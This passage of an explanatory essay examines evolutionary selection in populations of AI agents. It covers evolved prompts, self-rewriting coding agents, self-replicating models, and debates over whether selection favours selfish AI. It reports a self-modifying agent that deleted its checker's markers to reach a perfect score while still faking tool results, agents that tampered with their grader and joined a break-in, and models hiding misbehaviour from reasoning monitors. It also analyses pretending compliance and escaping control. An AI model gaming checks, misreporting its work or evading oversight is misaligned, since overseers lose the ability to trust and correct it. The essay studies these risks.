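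Haasdijk compared the two pressures using Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. In the control runs, τ between distance travelled and number of offspring was about 0.1. In the runs with the task, τ between pucks and offspring was clearly higher at poison levels up to 20 per cent and slightly higher at 50 per cent. He concludes that even a small difference in selection pressure can make one kind of selection outweigh the other.

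However, the figure for pucks already includes the harm they do, because a robot that dies early reaches fewer eggs and has fewer offspring. The two values therefore do not measure separate forces in the same population. The positive value for pucks at 50 per cent means that robots with more pucks still tended to leave more offspring despite the harm. To separate the benefit from the harm, a researcher would have to record how many eggs each genome reached and how often it was selected at those eggs. The number of eggs reached would show how much the poison reduced a genome's spread, and the rate of selection would show how much the puck count made up for it.

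## Selection among language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that sends text to a language model and acts on the replies. Developers usually leave the model as it is and change the instructions or code around it. In a population of such agents, the heritable part can therefore be a paragraph of English that people can read and another language model can rewrite.

### Twenty agents in a simulated market

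In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) evolved such instructions under two payment rules. Each run had 20 agents, which all used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The researchers switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, so any working had to appear in the output.

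Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer cost 500 units and length cost nothing. In the token condition, errors cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. The program deleted agents whose balance fell below zero. To replace each one, it randomly chose one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote that agent's prompt "with variation". Nobody told the agents or the rewriting model about payments or bankruptcy, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

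An agent broke even at 80 per cent accuracy under the first rule and at 100 tokens under the second. The starting populations were far from both, and their average agent lost more than 200 units a round, enough to go bankrupt in the fifth. The averages over ten runs per condition were:

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
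| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Late prompts in the accuracy condition contained phrases such as "Double-check your calculations". In the token condition, one prompt declared that "Silence is mandatory".

### What the neutral condition adds

The neutral condition had no payments. In each round, the program deleted two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Prompts still varied and were inherited, but nothing favoured one over another, so any change came from drift or mutation bias.

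Accuracy nevertheless rose from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, neither this rise nor the rise in tokens was statistically significant (p = 0.117 and p = 0.129, respectively). Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out some mutation bias, since a model that rewrites a prompt may tend to make it more elaborate.

Such a bias would strengthen the result in the token condition, where selection acted against it and final accuracy was 57 points below the neutral level. In the accuracy condition, bias may account for part of the improvement. The final difference in accuracy from the neutral runs was significant, but the difference in tokens was not. The neutral runs probably exaggerate this bias, though, because they replaced two agents a round, compared with 0.74 in the accuracy condition, so their prompts were rewritten more.

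The family trees also suggest selection. Of the 20 original lineages, an average of 6.7 survived in the neutral condition, 5.1 in the accuracy condition and 1.3 in the token condition. In eight of the ten token runs, all the final agents descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. Faster turnover can't explain this, because 1.99 agents were replaced per round in the token condition, almost exactly the neutral rate.

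### Explicit selection without a stated goal

The spread of terse prompts in the token condition is explicit selection, because the program ranked the survivors by profit under a payment rule that the experimenters had written. Pilgrim and colleagues themselves call the design akin to an evolutionary algorithm with "an economic fitness function". The collapse in accuracy may look like implicit selection, since nobody set the agents a goal and no rule in the token condition mentioned accuracy, but explicit selection does not require anyone to tell the variants the goal.

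The fall in accuracy is a correlated response to selection on token use. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average token use and average accuracy was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection did not create it. Multiplying five-digit numbers is difficult without writing down intermediate steps, and every step uses tokens. Under the token rule, a right answer and a wrong one of the same length earned the same profit. Accuracy therefore had no effect of its own on copying, so its selection gradient in Lande and Arnold's regression is zero.

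Selection did not override the designer's score. The average agent's result improved from a loss of 209 units a round to a loss of 60, even though accuracy fell. A company that wanted correct answers but rewarded its agents this way would have chosen the wrong score.

Implicit selection may also have occurred, but the experiment does not measure it. A prompt that forbids writing "a single word" may keep its effect through more rewrites than a mild request for brevity. If both prompts earned equal profits, the first would then leave more copies that stay terse, just as protected programs leave more intact copies in genetic programming. Pilgrim and colleagues have published the prompts, so a researcher could test this by rewriting each one many times and measuring how many tokens the copies use.

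Luck played some part in the accuracy condition. The program ranked agents by profit per round, so a newcomer that answered its first problem correctly tied with agents that had never made a mistake. An agent with 37 per cent accuracy has a 37 per cent chance of getting its first problem right.

Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up in which the market prices both token use and accuracy. Their averages allow a rough estimate of the break-even fine for an error. The final agents in the accuracy condition used 283 more tokens per problem than those in the token condition and made 84 fewer errors per 100 problems. At 1 unit per token, the extra working pays off if the fine exceeds 283/0.84, or about 337 units. This estimate applies only to this model and this kind of problem, and the basic payment would have to be higher to keep either type of agent solvent.

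### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In the market, a separate call to the model rewrote the prompts. Some coding agents change their own code instead. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proof with tests. Their system, the DGM, starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants:

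1. The DGM chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The DGM tests the child on programming tasks, starting with ten simple ones.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The last step is a pass-or-fail check. The underlying language model never changes, and the agents cannot modify the code that maintains the archive and chooses parents.

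The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the agent's score as a fraction of tasks solved and n is the number of its working children. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the DGM has explored less. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible. In an archive of three agents, the rule would work out as follows:

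| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 11% |

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14 to 38 per cent on part of Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. When the DGM always chose the best agent as the parent, it reached 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 30.0 per cent on Polyglot. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the difference between the two methods on Polyglot is large compared with the variation between runs.

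The designers wrote both factors in the parent rule, so both belong to explicit selection. An agent can still have more working children without scoring higher if its rewrites break less often. The second factor limits this advantage, because each working child makes the parent less likely to be chosen again. If two agents have the same score but one is four times as likely to produce a working child when chosen, it ends up with only about twice as many working children in the long run.

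About 51 per cent of new agents in the full DGM could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent did all the rewriting. Better programming skill could explain the difference, and selection for reliable rewriting could have added to it, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Persistence gives no advantage, because every agent in the archive stays there. Zhang and colleagues report that the higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the original, although some expensive agents performed worse than cheaper ones. Cost is not part of the rule for selecting parents, so the increase in cost resembles the extra tokens in the market's accuracy condition.

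### A perfect score without solving the problem

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to reduce false reports of tool use. When a conversation became very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a tool call it had not made, along with an invented result. In one case it listed tests as passed although it had run none.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever it ran a tool. The model could see these markers earlier in the conversation. If they appeared in the model's own text, the checking code flagged an imitated tool call. The DGM scored each agent on three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0 for using tools throughout without imitating any.

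One variant scored 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the checking code looked for in the record, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the code detected nothing even though the model could still invent tool results. The second-best agent scored 1.67 and had made real progress, for instance by deleting text that described tool calls it had never made.

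This is a proxy failure. The variant benefited only through its score and would lose that benefit if code outside its control recorded the markers. Under the parent rule of the main experiments, a perfect score would have prevented it from having further children, so it would have won the run but left no descendants, unlike the programs that evaded Ofria's test in Avida.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents while the agents rewrote themselves. They found that such cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible, but hiding them did not protect the markers on which the check depended.

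### When a good score predicts poor descendants

The DGM favours high-scoring parents on the assumption that a better programmer will also be better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by comparing agents' scores with the later success of their descendants. For the DGM and another score-guided system, SICA, the correlations on two benchmarks ranged from 0.27 to 0.44. A straight-line prediction from the score would therefore account for only about 7 to 19 per cent of the variation in descendants' success.

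Their own system, the HGM, scores an agent by its whole lineage. The score is the number of tests that the agent and its descendants have passed, divided by the number they have taken. Suppose two agents, A and B, have two children each, and every agent takes 60 tests.

| Agent | Own passes | Children's passes | Lineage pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 and 22 | 40% |
| B | 24 | 33 and 36 | 52% |

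The DGM's rule would choose A almost twice as often as B, while the HGM favours B. A rate based on few tests is unreliable, so the HGM draws a random value for each lineage from a range that narrows as results accumulate. It then expands the agent with the highest draw, which may not belong to the lineage with the highest rate.

The lineage measure correlated with descendants' success at 0.78 and 0.63, but it has an advantage over an agent's own score because it already includes results from descendants. HGM also found a better agent on SWE-bench Verified than the earlier methods did, with less than half the allocated processor time, and this result is stronger evidence that the measure is useful.

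The weak correlations do not mean that implicit selection was at work in the DGM. An agent that is good at self-improvement gains more places in the archive mainly when its descendants score well, so its advantage still depends on the score. The problem, as in PBT, is that the score at the time of copying poorly predicts later scores. The HGM corrects this by changing what the designer measures, so selection remains explicit.

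Later systems allow more of the process to evolve. In the DGM, a fixed, human-written procedure produces the instructions for each improvement. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that procedure editable too. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a coding agent alongside a reviewer that gives feedback before the full test. A coding agent could gain from a lenient reviewer, although the full test limits that advantage.

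### Agents that pay their way

None of the agents described so far paid for its computing or started its own copies. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent could do both. The agent would earn money, for instance by trading, and pay for its model and servers in cryptocurrency. Once it had saved enough, it would rent more servers for copies of itself, each with its own wallet. The paper's argument is about feasibility, and it gives no measured rate of earning or copying.

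In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) measured an economy of language-model agents, but the agents paid each other in an artificial currency. The highest bidder takes the next step in a task and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Agents also collect rewards from the task and pay rent. The system deletes bankrupt agents and makes altered copies of wealthy ones.

On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent in the best run. The average over runs was 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent of a single agent without the restrictions placed on the others. The designer uses wealth as the score, so the selection is explicit. Wealth can be a faulty measure, because a new agent always bids slightly more than its competitors, and the agent that acted just before it receives a high payment even if that earlier agent's step was useless.

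The clearest measurements from experiments that use real computing resources come from *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026). Its main population experiment used tiny models with about 27,000 parameters each. Each model has a genome, a text that serves as both a program and training data. Running the program trains a new model to reproduce the text, and errors in the reproduced text are the mutations.

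Each of the 100 models in a generation could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Its own training used some of these, and producing each offspring used 1 trillion of the remainder. The next generation was a random sample of all the offspring. Hintze did not score the models, so training with fewer operations or copying accurately could help a model spread only by increasing its number of working offspring.

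In 16 generations, the share of exact copies among a model's offspring rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. Two mutations were responsible:

| Model | Training cost (trillion operations) | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| After the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| After both | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation spread through implicit selection for copying fidelity. It increased the resources needed for training and reduced the number of offspring, but six times as many of those offspring were exact copies.

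In an earlier version, Hintze chose parents in proportion to their speed of replication, which made speed the designer's score. A mutant that barely trained its model received 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation. Explicit selection for a badly chosen score outweighed the implicit advantage of accurate copying.

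When Hintze scored a single lineage on a simple game, it learned to play perfectly in 107 steps. The computation needed to make a copy had doubled by the second step, from 11.5 to 23.1 trillion operations, because a mutation disrupted the rule for stopping training. The score did not include computation, so selection did not favor removing this mutation.

Implicit selection also arose in scored populations in another experiment. The models passed on their weights directly, and each wrote a program that copied its weights with slight mutations. Each additional success in 80 trials of the game multiplied a model's chance of becoming a parent by 1.2. Average performance rose from 50 per cent to no more than 60 per cent.

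In 12 populations with the highest mutation rate, nearly every working model began writing the same two extra characters, which turned the mutation instruction into a comment that the computer ignored. All their offspring were then exact copies, so none suffered a fatal mutation. If mutations kill a fraction L of a model's offspring, switching mutation off multiplies the number of survivors by 1/(1 − L). This outweighs an extra success in the game once L exceeds one-sixth. The change did not lower the score, but it ended further improvement. When Hintze gave exact copies a score of zero, all 80 further populations died out.

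These results do not apply directly to large models. Copying a large model's weight file takes little compute and introduces no errors, so any heritable differences would have to come from elsewhere, such as the prompts or code around the model. Hintze also trained a new model on text from Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial-type language model with 0.6 billion parameters. After 2 billion tokens and about two days on a data-centre processor, the copy had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. He estimates that making 100 better copies, each with about two-thirds of the parent's knowledge, would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

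## Whether human control of reproduction keeps the designer's measure in charge

In the experiments with language-model agents, one group of researchers set the copying rule and could stop the run. No single designer has that control over AI systems in general use. Companies, governments and individual users all influence which systems spread and which disappear. Philosophers and biologists disagree about whether these choices will keep selection working for human purposes.

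### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish. The argument runs in five steps:

1. AI systems vary, newer systems inherit features from older ones, and some leave more copies than others.
2. Natural selection therefore acts on AI systems.
3. Selection favours traits that help a system spread.
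4. Such traits include self-preservation, deception and the capture of power and resources.
5. Human selectors will not prevent this, because competition pushes them to give up control.

Hendrycks first applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI systems. Firms and armies adapt AI systems to different needs, so the systems vary. Developers reuse architectures and training data even when they train a system from scratch, so features pass from old systems to new ones. Accurate and efficient systems attract more users and imitators. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer for browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft now concentrates on Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

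For the fourth step, Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps spread a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. He imagines some companies telling their AI agents not to break the law, and others telling theirs not to get caught breaking it. Agents with the second rule can do everything the others can, and can also benefit from undetected lawbreaking. They would therefore perform better on average, and more companies would adopt them.

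The companies in this example choose which agents to copy by their results, so the selection is explicit. The problem is that their score includes profit but not lawbreaking, much as the token charge in the simulated market did not depend on accuracy. Implicit selection begins later in Hendrycks's story, when AI systems develop and copy their own successors.

Hendrycks expects human control to weaken gradually. In his scenario, a company checks an agent's output closely at first and drops the checks after months without errors. Later it gives the agent vaguer tasks, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist this trend lose to those that follow it. One developer's safe system doesn't solve the problem, because other developers' less altruistic systems can outcompete it. He does say that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition.

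*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand the influence of AI systems at humans' expense. Under this definition, a system is selfish if it helps people build AI that is more intelligent but harder to understand. Such a broad definition makes the fourth step easier to defend, but a system can meet it without tending to resist being switched off.

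### Domestication and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. The second step of the argument needs only a broad meaning that includes dog breeding. The evidence for the fourth step, such as male lions that kill their rivals' cubs, comes from blind selection, in which no foresighted agent decides which individuals reproduce.

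They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which grades populations on several scales instead of dividing them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. On these scales, AI development differs from typical evolution in the wild:

| Scale | Typical evolution in the wild | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
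| Source of variation | Mutation and recombination | Unclear, but often deliberate changes |
| Choice of what reproduces | Blind | Made by people with aims |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last difference the most important. The first is a weaker reason for reassurance. They argue that selection weakens when lineages borrow freely from each other. But a feature can spread by moving between lineages, as genes for antibiotic resistance do among bacteria, so borrowing may change what selection acts on rather than weaken it.

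On one definition, a population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems have been domesticated so far. People decided to build and release GPT-5, which did not arise from GPT-4 making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich also expect that competition would produce dangerous systems if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money.

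Against the fifth step, they point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite commercial competition. Airlines lose customers after accidents, and regulators and courts punish lax safety. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. These examples show that competition need not erode safety, but they are less informative about harms that buyers don't notice or that fall on other people, because customers have less reason to choose the safer product in those cases.

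A situationally aware AI system, one that understands what it is and how people select it, might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. A Darwinian explanation would also require deception to build up over many generations without the designers responding.

Ofria's self-copying programs in Avida weaken the objection that the argument is circular, because they evolved to evade his test without understanding it or having any prior motive to deceive. But they already controlled their own copying, so they do not show that a population whose reproduction humans fully control would evolve the same behaviour.

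### Dogs and hens

Boudry and Friederich's main example is the many dog breeds that people have selected for meekness and obedience. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or at least stop them from breeding, so aggression towards humans reduces a dog's realised fitness, although it might have increased a wild animal's. This is good evidence against the idea that selection always favours selfishness. But it helped the breeders that they could see aggression in everyday life and that a rejected dog had few ways to reproduce without them.

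Control of reproduction may not be enough. A breeder who decides exactly which hens have chicks can still produce more aggressive birds by selecting each hen for her own egg yield. Suppose four hens share a cage, and each lays 200 eggs a year when all are peaceful. If one is aggressive, she lays 20 more, but each of the others lays 40 fewer.

| Aggressive hens in the cage | Eggs per aggressive hen | Eggs per peaceful hen | Eggs per cage |
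|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 200 | 800 |
| 1 | 220 | 160 | 700 |
| 2 | 180 | 120 | 600 |
| 3 | 140 | 80 | 500 |
| 4 | 100 | – | 400 |

In every mixed cage, the aggressive hens lay 60 more eggs each than the peaceful ones. A breeder who keeps the best layers therefore breeds for aggression, and average yield eventually falls from 200 eggs to 100. Selecting the best cages instead favors peaceful hens. William Muir (1996) selected whole cages of hens this way and found that deaths decreased.

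The breeder in the example selects hens only for their egg yield, so the selection is explicit, and the fall in yield is not a case of implicit selection overriding it. An aggressive hen's daughters lay fewer eggs than she did because their cage-mates are now aggressive too. This loss appears in the transmission term of the Price equation.

The hens show that selfish behaviour can evolve even when humans fully control reproduction, so Boudry and Friederich cannot rely on that control alone. But the breeder can remove the advantage of aggression by scoring whole cages instead of individual hens, which counts against Hendrycks's fifth step. Similarly, a company that ranks AI agents by individual sales rewards agents for obstructing each other if doing so wins customers. It could rank whole teams instead.

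In a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, Ramsey and Tao deny that selfishness is the source of the danger. Selfishness and danger are worth separating because an AI weapon could obey its owners perfectly and still kill many people, while a program could spread widely by promoting itself and do little harm. In the hens' case, though, the harm did come from behaviour that Hendrycks would call selfish, because the aggressive birds gained at their neighbours' expense.

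### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

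This resembles the contrast between domestication and blind selection, but the three authors doubt that breeders of AI can stay in control. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Müller and Szathmáry's side (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), animal breeders selected traits that did not affect their control over reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape. In the terms used for Lande and Arnold's regression, the ability to escape would rise as a correlated response to selection on the designer's score.

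Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that greater ability does not bring a desire to escape. Chess programs now far outplay grandmasters and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves. Lo and Zhao (2026) mention a more relevant case in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. During a test at OpenAI in 2026, about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. The incident shows that capable agents can exceed the limits of a test, but not that selection over many generations made them do so.

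The disagreement over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, is about who does the selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that selection by many users, hobbyists and competitors is more like ecology than animal breeding. A company may select for docility, while online platforms select for engagement and attackers for the ability to do damage. Boudry replies that thousands of people bred dogs without central planning, and that selection by many people with different aims is still breeding. He argues that this variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve towards one selfish type.

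He is right that such selection is not blind, but it can still override the original designer's preferences. Suppose a company releases twice as many copies of a docile version of a model as of an engaging one, and users then share each engaging copy three times as often. The engaging version then gains 1.5 times as many new copies as the docile one. People chose at both stages, but the company's score no longer determines which version spreads.

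Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that the reproduction of AI systems must stay under centralised human control, which the press release says must be "absolute and complete". Their main reason is that any imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The gate example supports part of this argument, but in that example a limit on attempts worked even though the check was poor. Control therefore need not be perfect at every point to keep an unwanted lineage from spreading, as long as the lineage cannot get around the limit.

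In the longer version of his July 2026 PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry argues that today's systems are still far from an ecosystem scenario. Müller and his co-authors regard the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards open-ended evolution, but Boudry rightly objects that humans set the tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note that Boudry shares their view of uncontrolled evolution and disputes only how close it is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also argue that deception already emerges from training and that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour.

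In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, such as the air pollution from fossil fuels that countries burned instead of using nuclear power. He adds that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour, without understanding genetics. He believes that language models that deceive are only imitating deceptive people in their training data, and that whether a deployed model deceives anyone does not affect its future copies.

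That last point leaves out selection before release. If a misleading answer raises a model's score during training, or helps one version beat another in a comparison, developers will tend to keep whatever produced it, even if the model has no motive to mislead. The comparison with dogs is also incomplete, because judging by behaviour works only if animals or programs behave the same way when nobody is testing them.

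The two sides hold similar views on policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but expects some to appear eventually anyway. He thinks the result would resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are less confident because AI systems could evolve much faster than organisms. In one of their examples, reported in Stuff, a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them.

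### When selection favours helping people

Lo and Zhao of MIT study the question mathematically in a November 2026 draft. They model AI systems as lineages of running copies, called instances. In each generation, a helpful instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans, such as public health. A self-directed instance spends all its resources on making more instances.

With probability p, a failure of shared software or hardware hits every instance in a lineage at once. People then restore some of them: helpful instances with probability s, and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s. A lineage may also be able to restore instances without human help, and a stands for that ability as a fraction of the human capacity. If people give no other rewards and s is above one-half, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

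p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1),

with negative results counted as zero and results above 1 as 1.

Helping acts as insurance. It slows growth in normal generations but saves more of the lineage after a failure, and a severe loss reduces the size of every later generation. The first term, p/c, is larger when failures are common and help is cheap. The second becomes larger when people restore the wrong instances or when lineages can restore themselves. With a 2 per cent chance of failure and a cost of 10 per cent, the formula gives:

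| Chance that people restore a helpful instance | Lineage's own restoring ability, relative to humans' | Share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

General dependence on humans is therefore not enough. If helpful systems make humanity richer and people then support all AI systems equally, the self-directed ones benefit just as much without helping. People can do better by also rewarding helpful instances in normal times. Selection favours fully helpful lineages if (2s − 1)B is at least c, where s is the accuracy with which people identify helpful instances, B is the reward, and c is the output lost by helping, with B and c both measured as fractions of an instance's normal output of copies. At 90 per cent accuracy and a 10 per cent loss, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough.

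These conditions can disappear. Building its own means of recovery may take a lineage fewer resources than helping people. A growing number of AI systems may also have to share a fixed amount of human support. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort, but people who don't check may benefit just as much. In the model, selection among humans can then eliminate the checking. This is another possible cause of Hendrycks's fifth step, besides competition between companies.

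Lo and Zhao find that selection can favour AI systems that help humans, but too little to stop the human population from declining. Their simulations suggest that chance can greatly affect the outcome. Humans reached a lasting path of growth within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs that had the same starting point but different sequences of failures. In the model, AI systems that depend entirely on humans to restore them cannot drive the human population to zero, because their own numbers fall as humans become less able to restore them.

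Lo and Zhao also examine penalties, which bear directly on the dispute about imperfect control. Suppose people block a fraction of the copies of any system they judge to be self-directed, and their judgement is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A system can comply at a cost of 10 per cent of its growth, pretend to comply at a cost of 15 per cent, or copy itself through channels outside human control at a cost of 20 per cent. Relative growth is then:

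| Copies blocked | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Above that, mistaken penalties leave compliant systems with fewer copies than pretending would. The range widens when people judge more accurately. At an error rate of 5 per cent, compliance beats pretending by 0.855 to 0.85, even if people block every copy of a system they judge self-directed. If pretending reduces copying no more than complying does, however, no penalty favours compliance.

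So imperfect control doesn't always select for evasion, contrary to the general rule in the press release. But in the model the disadvantages of pretending and escaping are fixed, whereas evolution could reduce them. Lo and Zhao illustrate this risk with a 2025 experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Strong pressure led the models to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

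The effects of control may not last. If people stop penalising self-directed systems and restore all systems alike, a fully helpful lineage loses ground in every normal generation. If its numbers relative to a self-directed lineage fall by 5 per cent per AI generation, they drop to about 8 per cent of their starting value after 50 AI generations, taken here as one human generation.

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the real values are hard to estimate. Their model also assumes that AI systems pay for new copies from their own earnings, so it can show what selection would do in that situation, but not whether companies have already lost control of copying.

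### Who controls copying, and what partial control does

Some of the disagreements concern facts about who controls copying now, while others concern what selection would do if that control were partial. They call for different evidence:

| Disagreement | Concerns | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do developers still decide which systems spread? | Who controls copying | Counts of modified and shared copies of open-weight models |
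| Is competition removing human checks? | Who controls copying | How often people review and reject what agents do |
| Does selection for ability also increase escape? | Partial control | Escape attempts by successive models in the same secure test |
| Do imperfect checks favour evasion? | Partial control | Populations of agents evolved under checks with different error rates |
| Would defenders contain feral systems? | Partial control | Contests between self-copying agents and defenders on isolated machines |

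Boudry's claim that AI has always been domesticated belongs to the first group. Even if true, it would not show that breeders can keep control of systems they select for ability. The comparison with antibiotic resistance may correctly describe partial control without showing that anyone has lost control yet.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but want regulators to have measurable thresholds for deciding when an AI deployment needs controls on replication. One candidate is the average number of further copies that each unapproved copy leaves over its lifetime. If this number stays below 1, every unapproved lineage eventually dies out, although people may have to keep removing new ones. If it rises above 1, a lineage can grow without anyone's approval, even while developers still control most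 of the copying.
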